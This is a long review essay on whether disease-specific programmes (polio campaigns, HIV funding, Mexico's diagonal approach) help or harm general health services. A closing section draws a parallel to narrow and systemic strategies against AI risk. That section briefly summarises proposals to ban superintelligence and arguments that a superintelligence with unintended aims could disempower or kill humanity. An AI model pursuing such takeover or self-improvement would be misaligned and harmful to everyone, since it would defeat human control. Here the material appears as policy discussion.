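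Worldwide, DTP3 coverage was higher in countries that had been running polio campaigns for longer. But coverage had begun to rise before the campaigns started, and it kept rising for ten years or more. Most countries started their campaigns around 1996, so a change in donors' policies in the late 1990s would look the same as an effect of the campaigns. The number of campaigns a year made almost no difference to DTP3 coverage. In some countries, the share of births that were attended rose by about 10 percentage points as campaigns increased from none to two a year.

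The results within countries did not point in any one direction:

| Country | Comparison | Pattern in DTP3 coverage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 26 states, 1998–99 and 2005–06 | Seemed to fall with up to three or four campaigns a year in states with average or better coverage | Few such states had many campaigns |
| Nepal | 13 regions, 2001–2011 | Rose faster with up to two campaigns a year, with no extra gain beyond that | Result much weaker when older children were included |
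| Pakistan | 93 districts, 2006–2011 | No consistent pattern | Survey answers often relied on memory |
| Nigeria | Districts grouped by number of campaigns, 2003 and 2008 | Improved least where campaigns were most frequent | Those districts had the lowest coverage to begin with |

Such an analysis can easily mislead, as the one for Pakistan did not produce a consistent pattern. The researchers ran 75 tests at the 90 per cent confidence level, so chance alone should have produced seven or eight significant results. They found 18, but these pointed in different directions. Many of the tests also reused the same districts and years, so one oddity in the data could have affected several results.

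The most serious problem for these studies was how planners chose where to hold campaigns. Early campaigns covered whole countries, but planners later concentrated them in the places where polio persisted, which usually had the worst health services. By 2003 the Nigerian districts with the most campaigns already had far lower DTP3 coverage than the others. Poverty and political unrest probably slowed their progress more than polio work did. A simple comparison of districts would make the campaigns appear to cause the conditions that had led planners to hold them there.

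Closser and colleagues found no compelling evidence of widespread effects, good or bad. The margins of error were wide, so such effects can't be ruled out. But a large, general effect would probably have shown up in at least some of the analyses, so the results count against the strongest claims on both sides. The foundation that funded the research had a clear interest in favorable findings about polio eradication, but few of the findings were favorable.

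### Eight districts

The team also spent six weeks in each of eight districts, in seven countries. They chose districts that differed in the strength of their services and in the number of campaigns a year. In each, they carried out about 50 interviews, followed a polio campaign, and visited health posts on campaign days and ordinary days. The visits added to what they learned from interviews, since staff may not admit to closing a clinic.

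| District | DTP3 coverage in the region | Campaign days a year | Daily payment to campaign workers | What happened to other services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purba Champaran, India | 46% | 77 | $1.45 | Clinics stayed open, and staff rescheduled village vaccination sessions |
| SITE Town, Karachi, Pakistan | 48% | 55 | $2.42 | Some small clinics cancelled routine vaccination, but hospitals did not |
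| Kumbotso, Nigeria | 9% | 32 | $4.80 | Staff reported frequent interruptions |
| Camucuio, Angola | 27% | 9–24 | Lunch and a uniform for vaccinators | Almost no interruption |
| South Omo, Ethiopia | 38% | 12 | $1.93 | Small health posts typically closed |
| Nizamabad, India | 61% | 10 | $1.45 | No fall in patients |
| Rautahat, Nepal | 87% | 8 | $2.40 | Some health posts had no staff on campaign Sundays |
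| Rubavu, Rwanda | 80% | 3–5 | $1.60–8.00 | No interruption seen |

Whether clinics closed depended more on staffing than on the number of campaign days. Purba Champaran had the most campaign days, more than one day in five, but its managers moved staff around to keep clinics open. In South Omo, many health posts had only one worker and closed whenever she left to vaccinate, though this happened on only 12 days a year. Camucuio avoided closures by recruiting mostly students, teachers, farmers and traders rather than health workers.

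These findings are less certain than the table may suggest. The researchers could check patient records in only some of the districts. In Kumbotso, for example, complete records from two health facilities showed no obvious fall in patients during campaigns, although staff had described interruptions.

Some closures would have happened without polio campaigns. In Karachi, some health workers had not received their salaries for five months and others were on strike, but they still turned up for the campaigns, which paid reliably. Staff at some small health posts in Rautahat were absent so often that a campaign may have been an improvement, because they at least came in to collect vaccine. One official in Karachi blamed bad management, pointing out that services also failed between campaigns. He had a point, but the campaigns were still partly responsible, since closures did the most harm where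 there were the fewest staff to spare.

The time that campaigns took from other health services is easier to estimate than the number of patients who missed care as a result. In Nepal, 74 WHO and UNICEF staff, many of them funded by the polio programme, gave some help to other health services, while more than 92,000 government workers gave time to polio. Even if each of the 74 worked 250 days a year on general services alone, they would contribute 18,500 days, about a fifth of what the government workers would give up if each spent only one day on polio. *The Impact of Polio Eradication on Routine Immunization and Primary Health Care* therefore concludes that polio work reduced the time available for other care in all eight districts it studied. Nobody knows how much of that time health workers would otherwise have spent with patients.

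Daily payments also changed what health workers were willing to do. Organisers described them as money for transport and food, but many workers treated them as wages. In Nepal and Ethiopia, people would no longer join campaigns against other health problems without a daily allowance. In Kumbotso, some routine vaccinators reportedly left their posts during campaigns they had no part in, because nobody stopped them. Where campaigns were frequent, workers resented how little they earned for so much work.

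Some parents in Kumbotso asked why a health worker would bring free polio drops to a healthy child at home when parents had to buy every drug for a sick child at the hospital. For some, this was a reason to distrust the vaccine.

The researchers also saw gains. In Rubavu, senior officials who normally read reports in the capital came to see polio campaigns and inspected routine vaccination during their visits. In several districts, polio money had helped build the network of refrigerators that keeps vaccines cold. Campaign teams almost everywhere found and mapped people whom other services had missed. The Communication Initiative's *The Impact of Polio Eradication on Routine Immunization and Primary Health Care*, a summary of the article, quotes the team as saying that other services' use of this information "varied widely".

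India made the most deliberate attempt to use polio work to improve health more widely. From 2009, polio staff promoted routine vaccines, breastfeeding, handwashing and rehydration salts in the 107 sub-districts where the virus was hardest to stop. The government also filled vacant medical posts. DTP3 coverage rose strikingly in Bihar, the state that contains Purba Champaran, but Bihar had started its own routine immunisation drive at about the same time. One interviewee said the state did this partly because it feared that polio work was distracting health workers. The gain therefore cannot be credited to the polio programme alone, and may be partly due to a reaction against it.

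### Laboratories, outbreak staff and Ebola

Rodriguez, Neel and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of polio eradication efforts on health systems*, asked which polio activities had developed local health systems and which had distorted them. They used documents and more than 170 interviews from seven countries (Afghanistan, Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia and Nigeria) and from the programme's international leadership. They sorted the effects under headings such as who took part, what the programme did, whom it reached and who owned it. Cost was another heading, but the interviews produced no information about it.

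The clearest development was in disease surveillance. To find polio, health workers report every child who suddenly develops limp, weak limbs, and laboratories test samples for the virus. Bangladesh and Indonesia later used their polio laboratories for measles and rubella. In the eight districts that Closser's team visited, the polio reporting system often helped track other diseases that vaccines prevent, but never malaria or cholera. In the system's early years, WHO hired qualified government staff to run it, which probably weakened some national programmes.

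The strongest example of polio staff and facilities being used against another disease comes from Nigeria. When Ebola reached the country in 2014, experienced polio staff traced patients' contacts. This resembled their usual work of looking for cases, visiting homes and reacting quickly to outbreaks. Van den Ent, Mallya and colleagues (2017), in *Experiences and Lessons From Polio Eradication Applied to Immunization*, add that the government also used its polio emergency operations centre against Ebola. Rodriguez and colleagues credit the polio staff with helping to end the outbreak quickly.

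Nobody can know how Nigeria would have coped with Ebola without the polio staff and centre. But both existed because of polio, and the tasks matched the staff's training, so the response is good evidence that an eradication programme can build lasting capacity against other outbreaks. It does not show that the programme improved routine care. In 2013, the year before Ebola arrived, only 46 per cent of Nigerian infants had received three doses of DTP vaccine.

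The distortions mostly concerned attention and pay. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, polio campaigns paid health workers more than other health campaigns did, which drew them away from programmes that relied on government money. An Afghan official said staff preferred polio work because it had better funding, and visiting officials told them to concentrate on it because it was an emergency. Akinyemi, Adebayo and colleagues (2022), in *A qualitative exploration of the contributions of Polio Eradication Initiative*, heard similar accounts in 29 interviews in Nigeria. People who worked on both polio and other programmes said they had gained skills useful in both, but had heavy workloads and clashing schedules.

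Many of these problems grew after the early 2000s, when the polio programme separated from the Expanded Programme on Immunization at the international level. Routine immunisation was supposed to be one of the four pillars of polio eradication. Closser (2015) explains in *Why using polio infrastructure to support broader health services could help secure eradication* that it was neglected partly because polio managers thought they had little time and that routine services improved too slowly. Countries with strong health services still absorbed polio work, but in countries with weak ones the polio programme became a substitute for the health service.

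Rodriguez and her colleagues interviewed only people who had worked on polio eradication, and just 22 of them were front-line health workers. The interviewees knew the programme well but were probably less aware of patients who had gone without care because of it. The interviews are reliable evidence that particular gains and losses occurred, but much weaker evidence of how common or large they were.

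### How polio-funded staff spent their time

A survey of polio-funded staff offers numbers. In 2012 the international partners in polio eradication paid for 27,943 people in ten countries, including 11,181 in Nigeria and 9,743 in India. Their plan was for these staff to spend at least half their time strengthening immunisation. To see whether they did, the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, surveyed about 1,000 managers in 2013 and 2014. The 467 who replied estimated how their teams divided their time, as van den Ent, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Contribution of Global Polio Eradication Initiative–Funded Personnel*, report:

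| Activity | Share of staff time |
|---|---|
| Polio eradication | 46% |
| Routine immunisation | 22% |
| Measles and rubella control | 8% |
| Care of mothers and young children, including nutrition | 5% |
| New vaccines | 4% |
| Child health days | 4% |
| Strengthening health systems | 4% |
| Sanitation, emergencies, other diseases | 7% |

The agencies reached a total of 47 per cent by counting everything from routine immunisation to strengthening health systems towards their target. If the estimates held for all 27,943 people, routine immunisation alone received the equivalent of about 6,100 full-time workers, which would be a large contribution in countries short of staff. The contribution was smallest relative to polio work in the two countries where the virus has lasted longest, Afghanistan and Pakistan, where polio took 74 per cent and 64 per cent of staff time respectively.

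These figures are managers' estimates, not records of work done. More than half of the managers did not reply, and those who did had a reason to estimate generously because they were answering the agencies that had set the target. The survey also left out the far larger number of government health workers who joined polio campaigns, so it can show what the polio programme gave to other services but not what it took from them.

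The time that polio staff reported spending on routine immunisation did not match changes in coverage. Between 2013 and 2015, DTP3 coverage rose in six of the ten countries, stayed level in two and fell in two. Ethiopia gained the most, 14 percentage points, although its polio staff spent only 17 per cent of their time on routine immunisation. Polio staff in Angola spent 26 per cent, and coverage there fell by 13 points. Ten countries, several of them at war, are too few to establish what the staff achieved. The agencies' own employees acknowledged in van den Ent and colleagues' other paper that an intense focus on polio had sometimes undermined routine immunisation, notably where the virus was still spreading.

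*Assessing the Effectiveness of House-to-House Visits on Routine Oral Polio Immunization Completion* reports that in Ethiopia and India, the odds that a child had completed the routine polio doses were 2.2 times as high if the mother or other carer remembered a visit from a community worker. The researchers adjusted for literacy, length of residence and whether the carer worked outside the home. However, families who remember a visit may have already been more interested in vaccination, and the study did not count other vaccines.

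### Gains and losses that cancel out

The findings from the eight districts suggest why the statistical results were so close to zero. In a hypothetical example, 20 districts have equally frequent polio campaigns. In ten, good managers use the new refrigerators and supervisors for every vaccine, and DTP3 coverage rises by 4 points. In the other ten, health posts close during campaigns and coverage falls by 4 points. The average change is zero, although polio work affected every district. An official who read only the average would not know to copy the good managers' practice or to keep health posts open during campaigns.

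Closser and colleagues think that something like this happened, but other explanations also fit. Campaigns may have had very little effect anywhere, or the data may have been too crude to detect an effect. National averages hide the difference between Bihar, which had nine or ten campaigns in 2011, and Andhra Pradesh, which had two. A new refrigerator or a lost working day may matter to a clinic without noticeably changing DTP3 coverage. Errors in the coverage figures can also be larger than the effects researchers are looking for. For Nigeria, Akinyemi and colleagues cite 66 per cent in 2014, while van den Ent and colleagues use 46 per cent for 2013 and 56 per cent for 2015.

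The case studies also cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the researchers chose districts that differed from one another rather than typical ones, and arrived more than a decade after most of the campaigns had started.

A better study would need to start before the campaigns do. Researchers would record how many patients each clinic sees a day, whether its refrigerators work and whether it has syringes, because campaigns affect these sooner than they affect national coverage. Withholding vaccination from districts where polio is spreading would be unethical, but managers could draw lots to decide how each district runs its campaigns, for example with clinic nurses or with teachers and students. Researchers would classify districts beforehand as having strong or weak services, then compare the two methods within each group. This would show which method does less harm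 in each group, but not what would have happened without a campaign.

Such a study would need about 1,600 children for each method to detect a difference of 5 percentage points when about half of children are vaccinated, or about 6,400 in total to cover both strong and weak districts. The real number would be several times higher, because children in the same district share clinics and so tend to have similar results.

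In 2002, Loevinsohn and colleagues asked future eradication programmes to collect figures on health services from the start. Ten years later, Closser's team could not obtain even the dates and places of past polio campaigns in Ethiopia, Rwanda or Angola. Some governments had no such records, and others were reluctant to share them.

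## Whether disease programmes can build general services that last

The polio campaign's benefits to clinics, such as refrigerators and supervision, were mostly side effects. In Mexico, Jaime Sepúlveda, of the National Institute of Public Health, and Julio Frenk, health minister from 2000 to 2006, wanted to make such benefits a deliberate aim. They argued that governments should choose a few urgent health problems and use the money and attention these attract to repair the services everyone uses. They called this the diagonal approach.

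### The diagonal approach in Mexico

Ooms, Van Damme and colleagues (2008), in *The 'diagonal' approach to Global Fund financing*, quote the two men's definition of the diagonal approach as a strategy that uses "explicit intervention priorities to drive the required improvements into the health system". These improvements included better staffing, financing, drug supply and quality control.

Suppose a donor offers a country money to treat HIV. Under selective primary health care, the government would add HIV drugs to its short list of cheap measures and leave the rest of the service unchanged. Under integration, it would merge the HIV programme into the ordinary clinics. Under the diagonal approach, it could keep a separate HIV budget and targets, but would spend part of the money on a laboratory and a drug store that served every patient.

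Before 1985, Mexican children received vaccines only in clinics, when their mothers asked. *Aumento de la sobrevida en menores de cinco años en México* (Sepúlveda, Bustreo and colleagues, 2007) describes how a polio vaccination day in 1985 grew into vaccination weeks in 1988 and National Health Weeks from 1993. Twice a year, health workers took vaccines, vitamin A, deworming tablets and rehydration salts to children at home, at school or in clinics. A measles epidemic in 1989–1990, with more than 70,000 cases and 6,000 deaths, had pushed the government to act. In a 1990 survey, only 42 per cent of children aged one to four had received all their vaccines. Within three years the figure was above 92 per cent, and a computer register held individual records for almost 12 million children.

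The contents of the health weeks closely resembled the selective package that Walsh and Warren proposed in 1979. The register is a better example of a general improvement, because staff could use it for any vaccine that Mexico added later.

Under-five mortality in Mexico fell from 64 per 1,000 births in 1980 to 23 in 2005. Sepúlveda and his co-authors acknowledge that they could not establish the cause. Their figures show that the rate fell by 20 per cent between 1980 and 1985, before nearly all of these measures began, and by 14 to 24 per cent in each later five-year period. Deaths from diarrhoea give the approach more support. They fell by 24 per cent in 1980–1985 and by 61 per cent in 1990–1995, when the health weeks started. But in those years, to keep out cholera, the government also chlorinated water and banned the use of sewage to irrigate vegetables. This addressed the causes of illness,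 as the delegates at Alma-Ata had wanted, and the figures cannot separate its effect from that of the health weeks.

Frenk's own reform was broader. In 2000 half of Mexican families had no health insurance, and a public scheme called Seguro Popular began to enrol them in 2004. Frenk (2007) explains in *Tender puentes* that the law entitled each family to a defined list of treatments, which grew from 13 in an earlier anti-poverty programme to more than 250. The government also used the list to plan clinics, buy drugs and train staff. The health ministry's budget rose by 69 per cent in real terms during his time in office. A general promise of better services might not have won that much money. According to *XVII International AIDS Conference*, a report of the 2008 meeting, Frenk argued there that strengthening a health system without explicit priorities mostly helps the better-off. The smallpox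 veterans had similarly observed that the people who came to clinics were usually the better educated.

President López Obrador's government replaced Seguro Popular in January 2020, although the programme used Mexico's own money and had passed Congress with support from all parties. A programme that does not depend on foreign donors can still be ended by a new government.

### HIV money and general care

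The largest test of whether funding for specific diseases helps or harms general services came with HIV. Between 2002 and 2006 about a third of donors' spending on health and population programmes went to HIV, much of it through PEPFAR, the United States' emergency AIDS programme, and the Global Fund, an international fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

Rwanda received a great deal of this money. Within five years its national programme reached nearly everyone who needed HIV prevention or treatment. *Transitioning to Country Ownership of HIV Programs in Rwanda* gives part of the credit to the country's decentralised health service and to policies that let less specialised staff take over some tasks. Shepard, Zeng and colleagues (2012), in *A Controlled Study of Funding for Human Immunodeficiency Virus/Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*, picked 25 rural health centres at random from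 those that had started HIV treatment between 2002 and 2006. They matched each with a centre that had no HIV services but had the same type of owner, the same payment scheme and a similar district income. They then asked whether other care had grown faster in one group than in the other. The centres' averages were:

| Per health centre | Without HIV services, 2002–03 | Without HIV services, 2006–07 | With HIV services, 2002–03 | With HIV services, 2006–07 |
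|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working on general care | 9.5 | 13.5 | 13.7 | 17.0 |
| Visits by sick children under five | 1,794 | 3,040 | 2,179 | 4,023 |
| Visits to monitor children's growth | 4,156 | 4,189 | 2,652 | 5,044 |
| Doses of tuberculosis vaccine | 736 | 613 | 959 | 919 |

After adjusting for insurance, payment schemes and other differences, the researchers found that seven of nine general services had grown faster in the centres with HIV care. Only the increase in tuberculosis vaccination, about 10 per cent, came close to statistical significance. They calculated an 8 per cent probability that chance alone would produce such a lopsided result. That figure is probably too low, because four of the nine services were childhood vaccines, which rise and fall together depending on how many families bring their infants.

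HIV care drew staff away from general care. A centre that started it had 2.7 fewer people working on general care than expected from its matched centre, and 3.3 more working on HIV. General services did not shrink as a result. Perhaps some staff had been underused, as Henderson believed of health workers in poor countries, or perhaps the HIV staff and equipment also helped other patients.

Fan, Silverman and Glassman (2012), in *Does HIV/AIDS Funding Undermine Health Systems?*, object that officials did not assign the HIV money at random and may have given it to the best-run centres, which would have improved faster anyway. The centres with HIV care started with an average of 44 per cent more general staff than the others, which supports this suspicion. Comparing growth removes the effect of a constant advantage, such as a larger building, but not that of a better manager, who could make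 a centre grow faster.

Two other studies had similar findings. *Integrating HIV clinical services into primary health care in Rwanda* (2009) compared facilities before and after they introduced HIV care, and found no decline in children's services, reproductive health or general treatment. *The effects of an HIV project on HIV and non-HIV services* found more tuberculosis care, immunisation and malaria treatment for children at Kampala clinics that an HIV project had supported. The three studies make it unlikely that HIV money badly damaged general care in these clinics. They are weaker evidence that the money improved care, because other reforms were under way. In Rwanda, for example, clinics that were paid for each service gave about 11 per cent more DTP vaccine than clinics that were not.

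Pfeiffer and Chapman (2019), in *NGOs, austerity, and universal health coverage in Mozambique*, describe a less encouraging case. Mozambique's health ministry first treated HIV in separate "day hospitals", but soon moved treatment into ordinary health centres because it could not otherwise reach enough patients. This integrated delivery, but more than 90 per cent of PEPFAR's money still bypassed the state budget and went to American non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The NGOs trained nurses, employed their own community workers and had overstretched clinic staff fill in separate data forms. In one health centre, nurses often did not know which organisation a community worker belonged to. In 2017 the national service reportedly lost nearly 300 workers to better-paid NGO jobs.

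After more than a decade of HIV aid to Mozambique, treatment had reached over half of infected people, but there were more people per health facility in 2015 than in 2009. Pfeiffer and Chapman blame both the NGOs and the International Monetary Fund, which limited public spending. They have no comparison country, so they cannot show how much each contributed, or whether general care would have been worse without the aid. Even so, Mozambique's experience suggests that sharing a building with an HIV programme does little for a clinic if the programme keeps its money, managers and records separate.

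### Does integration dilute a programme that works?

The most common objection to integration is that a programme with trained specialists and a clear target may lose both when it joins an overloaded clinic. Zambia's tuberculosis programme suffered badly when the government merged it quickly into general services, according to research that Ooms and colleagues cite.

The controlled studies give the objection some support. Cochrane's *Integrating healthcare services in low- and middle-income countries*, a 2011 review, found only nine studies good enough to include, five of them randomised trials. In five studies, managers added a service to an existing one, such as HIV testing for tuberculosis patients or family planning advice at a vaccination clinic. This probably increased the use of services but did not clearly improve health. The other four compared special programmes with services fully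 merged into routine care. Merging probably reduced people's use and knowledge of those services, and may have made no difference to outcomes such as child survival.

These nine studies provide little evidence for a worldwide policy. SUPPORT Summaries (2017) lists the study countries as India, South Africa, Nepal, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia and Zimbabwe, and the review's search for studies ended in September 2010. The services also differed so much that the result for family planning may not apply to tuberculosis.

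Atun and colleagues included weaker study designs in their 2008 review and were more favourable to integration, though they also judged the evidence too weak for clear conclusions. Their best example was Tanzania, where treating sexually transmitted infections in ordinary clinics reduced new HIV infections by 40 per cent. But the Cochrane reviewers found a programme that merged HIV prevention into local services without reducing new infections.

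Halfdan Mahler answered the dilution objection in 1966, before he led WHO. Ooms and colleagues quote him as writing that "integration is not synonymous with a laissez-faire approach". He thought integration required all of a programme's specialists, as planners, teachers and assessors, which is close to what Henderson later demanded for smallpox. On this view, integration fails when a ministry uses it to dismiss its experts. Atun and colleagues report a similar rule from another review, that a government should merge a programme only where clinics can take it on, and should merge its management at the same time.

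Defenders of integration can also point out that a separate programme can grow only so far. Ooms and colleagues, some of whom worked for AIDS organisations, cite an estimate that treating everyone with HIV in Africa would take the equivalent of 427,500 full-time health workers. No separate programme could recruit that many without stripping general clinics of their staff.

### A proposal for tuberculosis

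In *Resolving the vertical versus horizontal conundrum*, Perry, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose to avoid dilution by giving the work to community health workers who visit every home. Tuberculosis programmes usually wait for patients to come to a clinic. Under the proposal, a worker would visit each household every month, ask about coughs, collect a sputum sample from anyone with symptoms and supervise the months of treatment if the laboratory found tuberculosis. The same worker would deal with vaccination, pregnancy, malaria and high blood pressure.

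The programme would have one part-time worker for every 25 households and one full-time worker, with more training, to lead every eight part-timers. It would cost $26 per person a year, about four times as much as an average community health worker programme today. Walsh and Warren's model district of 500,000 people would need 4,000 part-time and 500 full-time workers and would spend $13 million a year, about 20 times what the selective package of 1979 would have cost, after adjusting for inflation.

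The model comes from Bangladesh, where BRAC, a very large NGO, began using village workers against tuberculosis in 1984. By 1997 the disease was half as common in districts with BRAC's programme as in those without it. The country now cures 96 per cent of the patients it treats, compared with 20 per cent in 1987. These results are impressive for a programme whose workers also did many other jobs. But nobody assigned the districts at random, incomes have risen a great deal since the 1980s, and several of Perry's co-authors work for BRAC.

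Perry and his co-authors present the plan as a way to "do more with less" while donors cut their budgets. They estimate that it would return $13 for every dollar over 20 years through cheaper health care and higher productivity among healthier people. As with smallpox, much of that return would not go to the health ministry, which would have to provide the $26 up front. The model also involves donors, since BRAC's tuberculosis work has relied on the Global Fund as well as on profits from BRAC's own businesses.

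### When the polio money ends

An eradication programme is supposed to close, so the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) has asked countries to plan how to fund its staff, laboratories and reporting systems from other budgets. The partners call this polio transition.

Some countries receive large amounts of polio funding. If managers' estimates of how polio-funded staff spent their time were right, ending this funding without replacing it would remove the equivalent of about 6,100 full-time workers from routine immunisation in the ten countries surveyed, as well as most polio surveillance.

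India is the most hopeful example. Its government has gradually taken on more of the cost of the polio surveillance network that WHO built there, which now also tracks measles and other diseases. India has a much larger tax base than most countries that relied on polio money, and it had years to prepare after its last wild case in 2011.

The handover is much harder where health services are weak, as in Nigeria. The government agency responsible for primary care already coordinated the polio work, which should make a handover easier. But the people Akinyemi and colleagues interviewed attributed the campaign's advantage over other health programmes partly to ample funding, strong political commitment and the urgency of a clear target, all of which are likely to weaken once polio is gone. Skills in planning and in mapping remote settlements could last longer if someone keeps employing the people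 who have them. Akinyemi and colleagues urged the government to move the staff and equipment into other programmes before the money ended.

Donor cuts forced the Global Polio Eradication Initiative to plan for a budget about 40 per cent smaller in 2026, while wild polio was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

### When American money stopped

In January 2025 the United States suspended nearly all foreign aid, and by July it had closed USAID, the agency that had paid for much of its health work abroad. PEPFAR continued on a smaller scale. Recipient governments had planned for donors to withdraw over years, but some programmes had to stop work within days.

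Separate clinics were among the first to close. In South Africa, NGOs had used American money to run clinics for gay men, sex workers and transgender people, many of whom avoided public clinics because staff treated them badly. When the NGO clinics shut in early 2025, the health ministry told their patients to go to public ones. The public clinics stayed open because the government paid for them, which is a strong argument for integrated delivery. But Atun and colleagues had accepted separate programmes for groups like these, because they are hard to reach in any other way.

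The cuts also stopped work on the Demographic and Health Surveys in February 2025. USAID had paid for these household surveys, which many poor countries use to measure child deaths and vaccination. The Gates Foundation later paid to finish some of the surveys under way, but researchers will still find it harder to measure how the cuts affected child health in the countries that relied most on American aid.

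Rwanda shows the limits of integration. It put HIV care into ordinary clinics, but foreign money helped drive the expansion from the start. *Improving health outcomes through concurrent HIV program scale-up and health system development* lists early awards of $30.5 million from the World Bank, $34 million from the Global Fund and $39 million from PEPFAR. *Sustaining Rwanda's HIV response after elimination of PEPFAR funding*, a modelling study, concludes that Rwanda must quickly replace the American money to limit the damage to treatment and prevention. The study is a projection and does not compare Rwanda with countries that kept HIV care separate. Integration probably means that Rwandan patients still have clinics and nurses, but the country still needs money for the drugs.

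Governments and donors had agreed on a slower change in the Lusaka Agenda, launched in December 2023. This non-binding agreement called on the Global Fund, Gavi and similar bodies to do more for primary health care and to help countries move towards paying for their own services. The US State Department's America First Global Health Strategy, published in September 2025, shares the second aim. The United States would at first keep paying for drugs, tests and front-line health workers, then pass the cost to governments under agreements with each country. It would also spend less on NGOs. Pfeiffer and Chapman wanted this too, but they wanted donors to give the money to public health services, whereas under the strategy donors would eventually leave.

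Ooms and colleagues argued in 2008 that expecting the poorest countries to become self-sufficient was "a recipe for failure". Basic care, including AIDS treatment, cost an estimated $40 per person. They assumed that a government could raise 20 per cent of national income in revenue and spend 15 per cent of that on health, so a country would need a national income of about $1,330 a head to afford it. In 2004, public health spending was below $10 per person in 37 of the 54 low-income countries. Ooms and colleagues concluded that donors should commit to permanent support. The events of 2025 showed how quickly a donor can break such a commitment, but they did not make the poorest countries more able to pay for care themselves.

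Ooms and colleagues also gave a reason to keep some aid tied to particular diseases. Between 1999 and 2005, the International Monetary Fund's programmes in 29 African countries allowed governments to spend an average of only 27 cents of each extra dollar of aid, with the rest going to reserves or debt. Disease programmes often escaped these limits because their money did not pass through the state budget. Finance ministries could also use aid to replace their own health spending. In 2002 Uganda's finance ministry planned to cut its health spending by as much as the Global Fund gave, until the Fund objected. A donor who moves disease money into the national budget, as the Lusaka Agenda encourages, therefore needs some assurance that the health service will receive it.

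In Mozambique, PEPFAR's money was roughly equal to the health ministry's entire budget. If the government had replaced all of it in 2015, health would have taken about 18 per cent of public spending instead of 9, more than the 15 per cent that African governments had promised to aim for. The government would not have to pay for the NGOs' offices and foreign salaries, but the ministry cannot tell how much that would save because the NGOs do not show it their budgets.

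## Narrow and systemic strategies against AI risk

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree in a way that recalls the arguments inside WHO in the 1970s. Some favor narrow strategies, which target one dangerous capability or one catastrophic outcome, usually the creation of an AI system that humans could not control. Others favor systemic strategies, which strengthen the general ability of governments, courts, companies and the public to cope with many kinds of harm from AI, such as fraud, unfair hiring software or attacks on hospital computers.

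Lawyers who work on AI use "vertical" and "horizontal" differently from public health experts. A vertical rule covers one sector, such as medical devices, and a horizontal rule covers all sectors, as most of the European Union's AI Act does. A ban on one dangerous kind of AI would be horizontal in this sense, although its aim is as narrow as that of smallpox eradication.

Few writers, if any, have compared the debate over health campaigns with the one over AI risk. The best-known statement to mention AI and disease together dates from May 2023, when leading AI scientists and chief executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). The signatories compared the size of the dangers but did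 not discuss whether methods that had worked against a disease would work against AI. The history of clinics in Bihar or Chad can therefore suggest questions about AI policy, but it is not evidence about AI.

### Narrow proposals

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that outperforms people at practically all intellectual work. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban it permanently. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and the United States would seek international agreements to stop anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the same office, shows that the bill defines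 superintelligence more broadly than usual. The definition includes systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Some violations of Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

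Casar has also proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that he called the bill a priority for the new Congress and hoped for some Republican votes. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill.

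Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most uncompromising case for a ban on building superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the aims its builders intend, and that one with other aims would kill everyone. They want an international treaty that stops the work everywhere and supervises large collections of AI chips. No government has adopted their plan.

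*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning to an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out earlier, in which machines start to improve themselves rapidly, become superintelligent, and turn out to have lethal aims. El Louadi questions each step. Yudkowsky and Soares need every step to be close to certain, since three steps that are each 90 per cent likely make the outcome only 73 per cent likely. Supporters of a ban can make their case with much lower odds, because most people would consider a far smaller chance of extinction worth preventing.

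### Systemic proposals

The fullest argument for a systemic strategy is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because firms and public services take decades to reorganise around a new technology. They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm from any source and recover from it. Their measures include AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and better software defences. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for instance by concentrating it in a few hands.

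Jamie Bernardi and colleagues made a related case in their 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Developers can control what a new model does and who may use it, but that control weakens as similar models become cheaper and spread. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to prepare for capabilities that it can't keep contained, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or repairing the damage. Their examples range from election manipulation to loss of control over AI systems that make important decisions.

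Some of these ideas have become law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. All three laws improve government's general ability to notice problems, but lawmakers wrote them mainly with extreme risks in mind.

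Someone who cares only about preventing human extinction might still prefer a systemic strategy. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives a reason.

Harms from AI systems already in use, such as political and social damage, can magnify other threats to humanity's survival. The paper describes how this could happen but doesn't estimate the size of the effects, and it is presented as a first step, so it cannot show that repairing institutions would reduce the danger as much as a ban would.

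### Amodei's mixed plan

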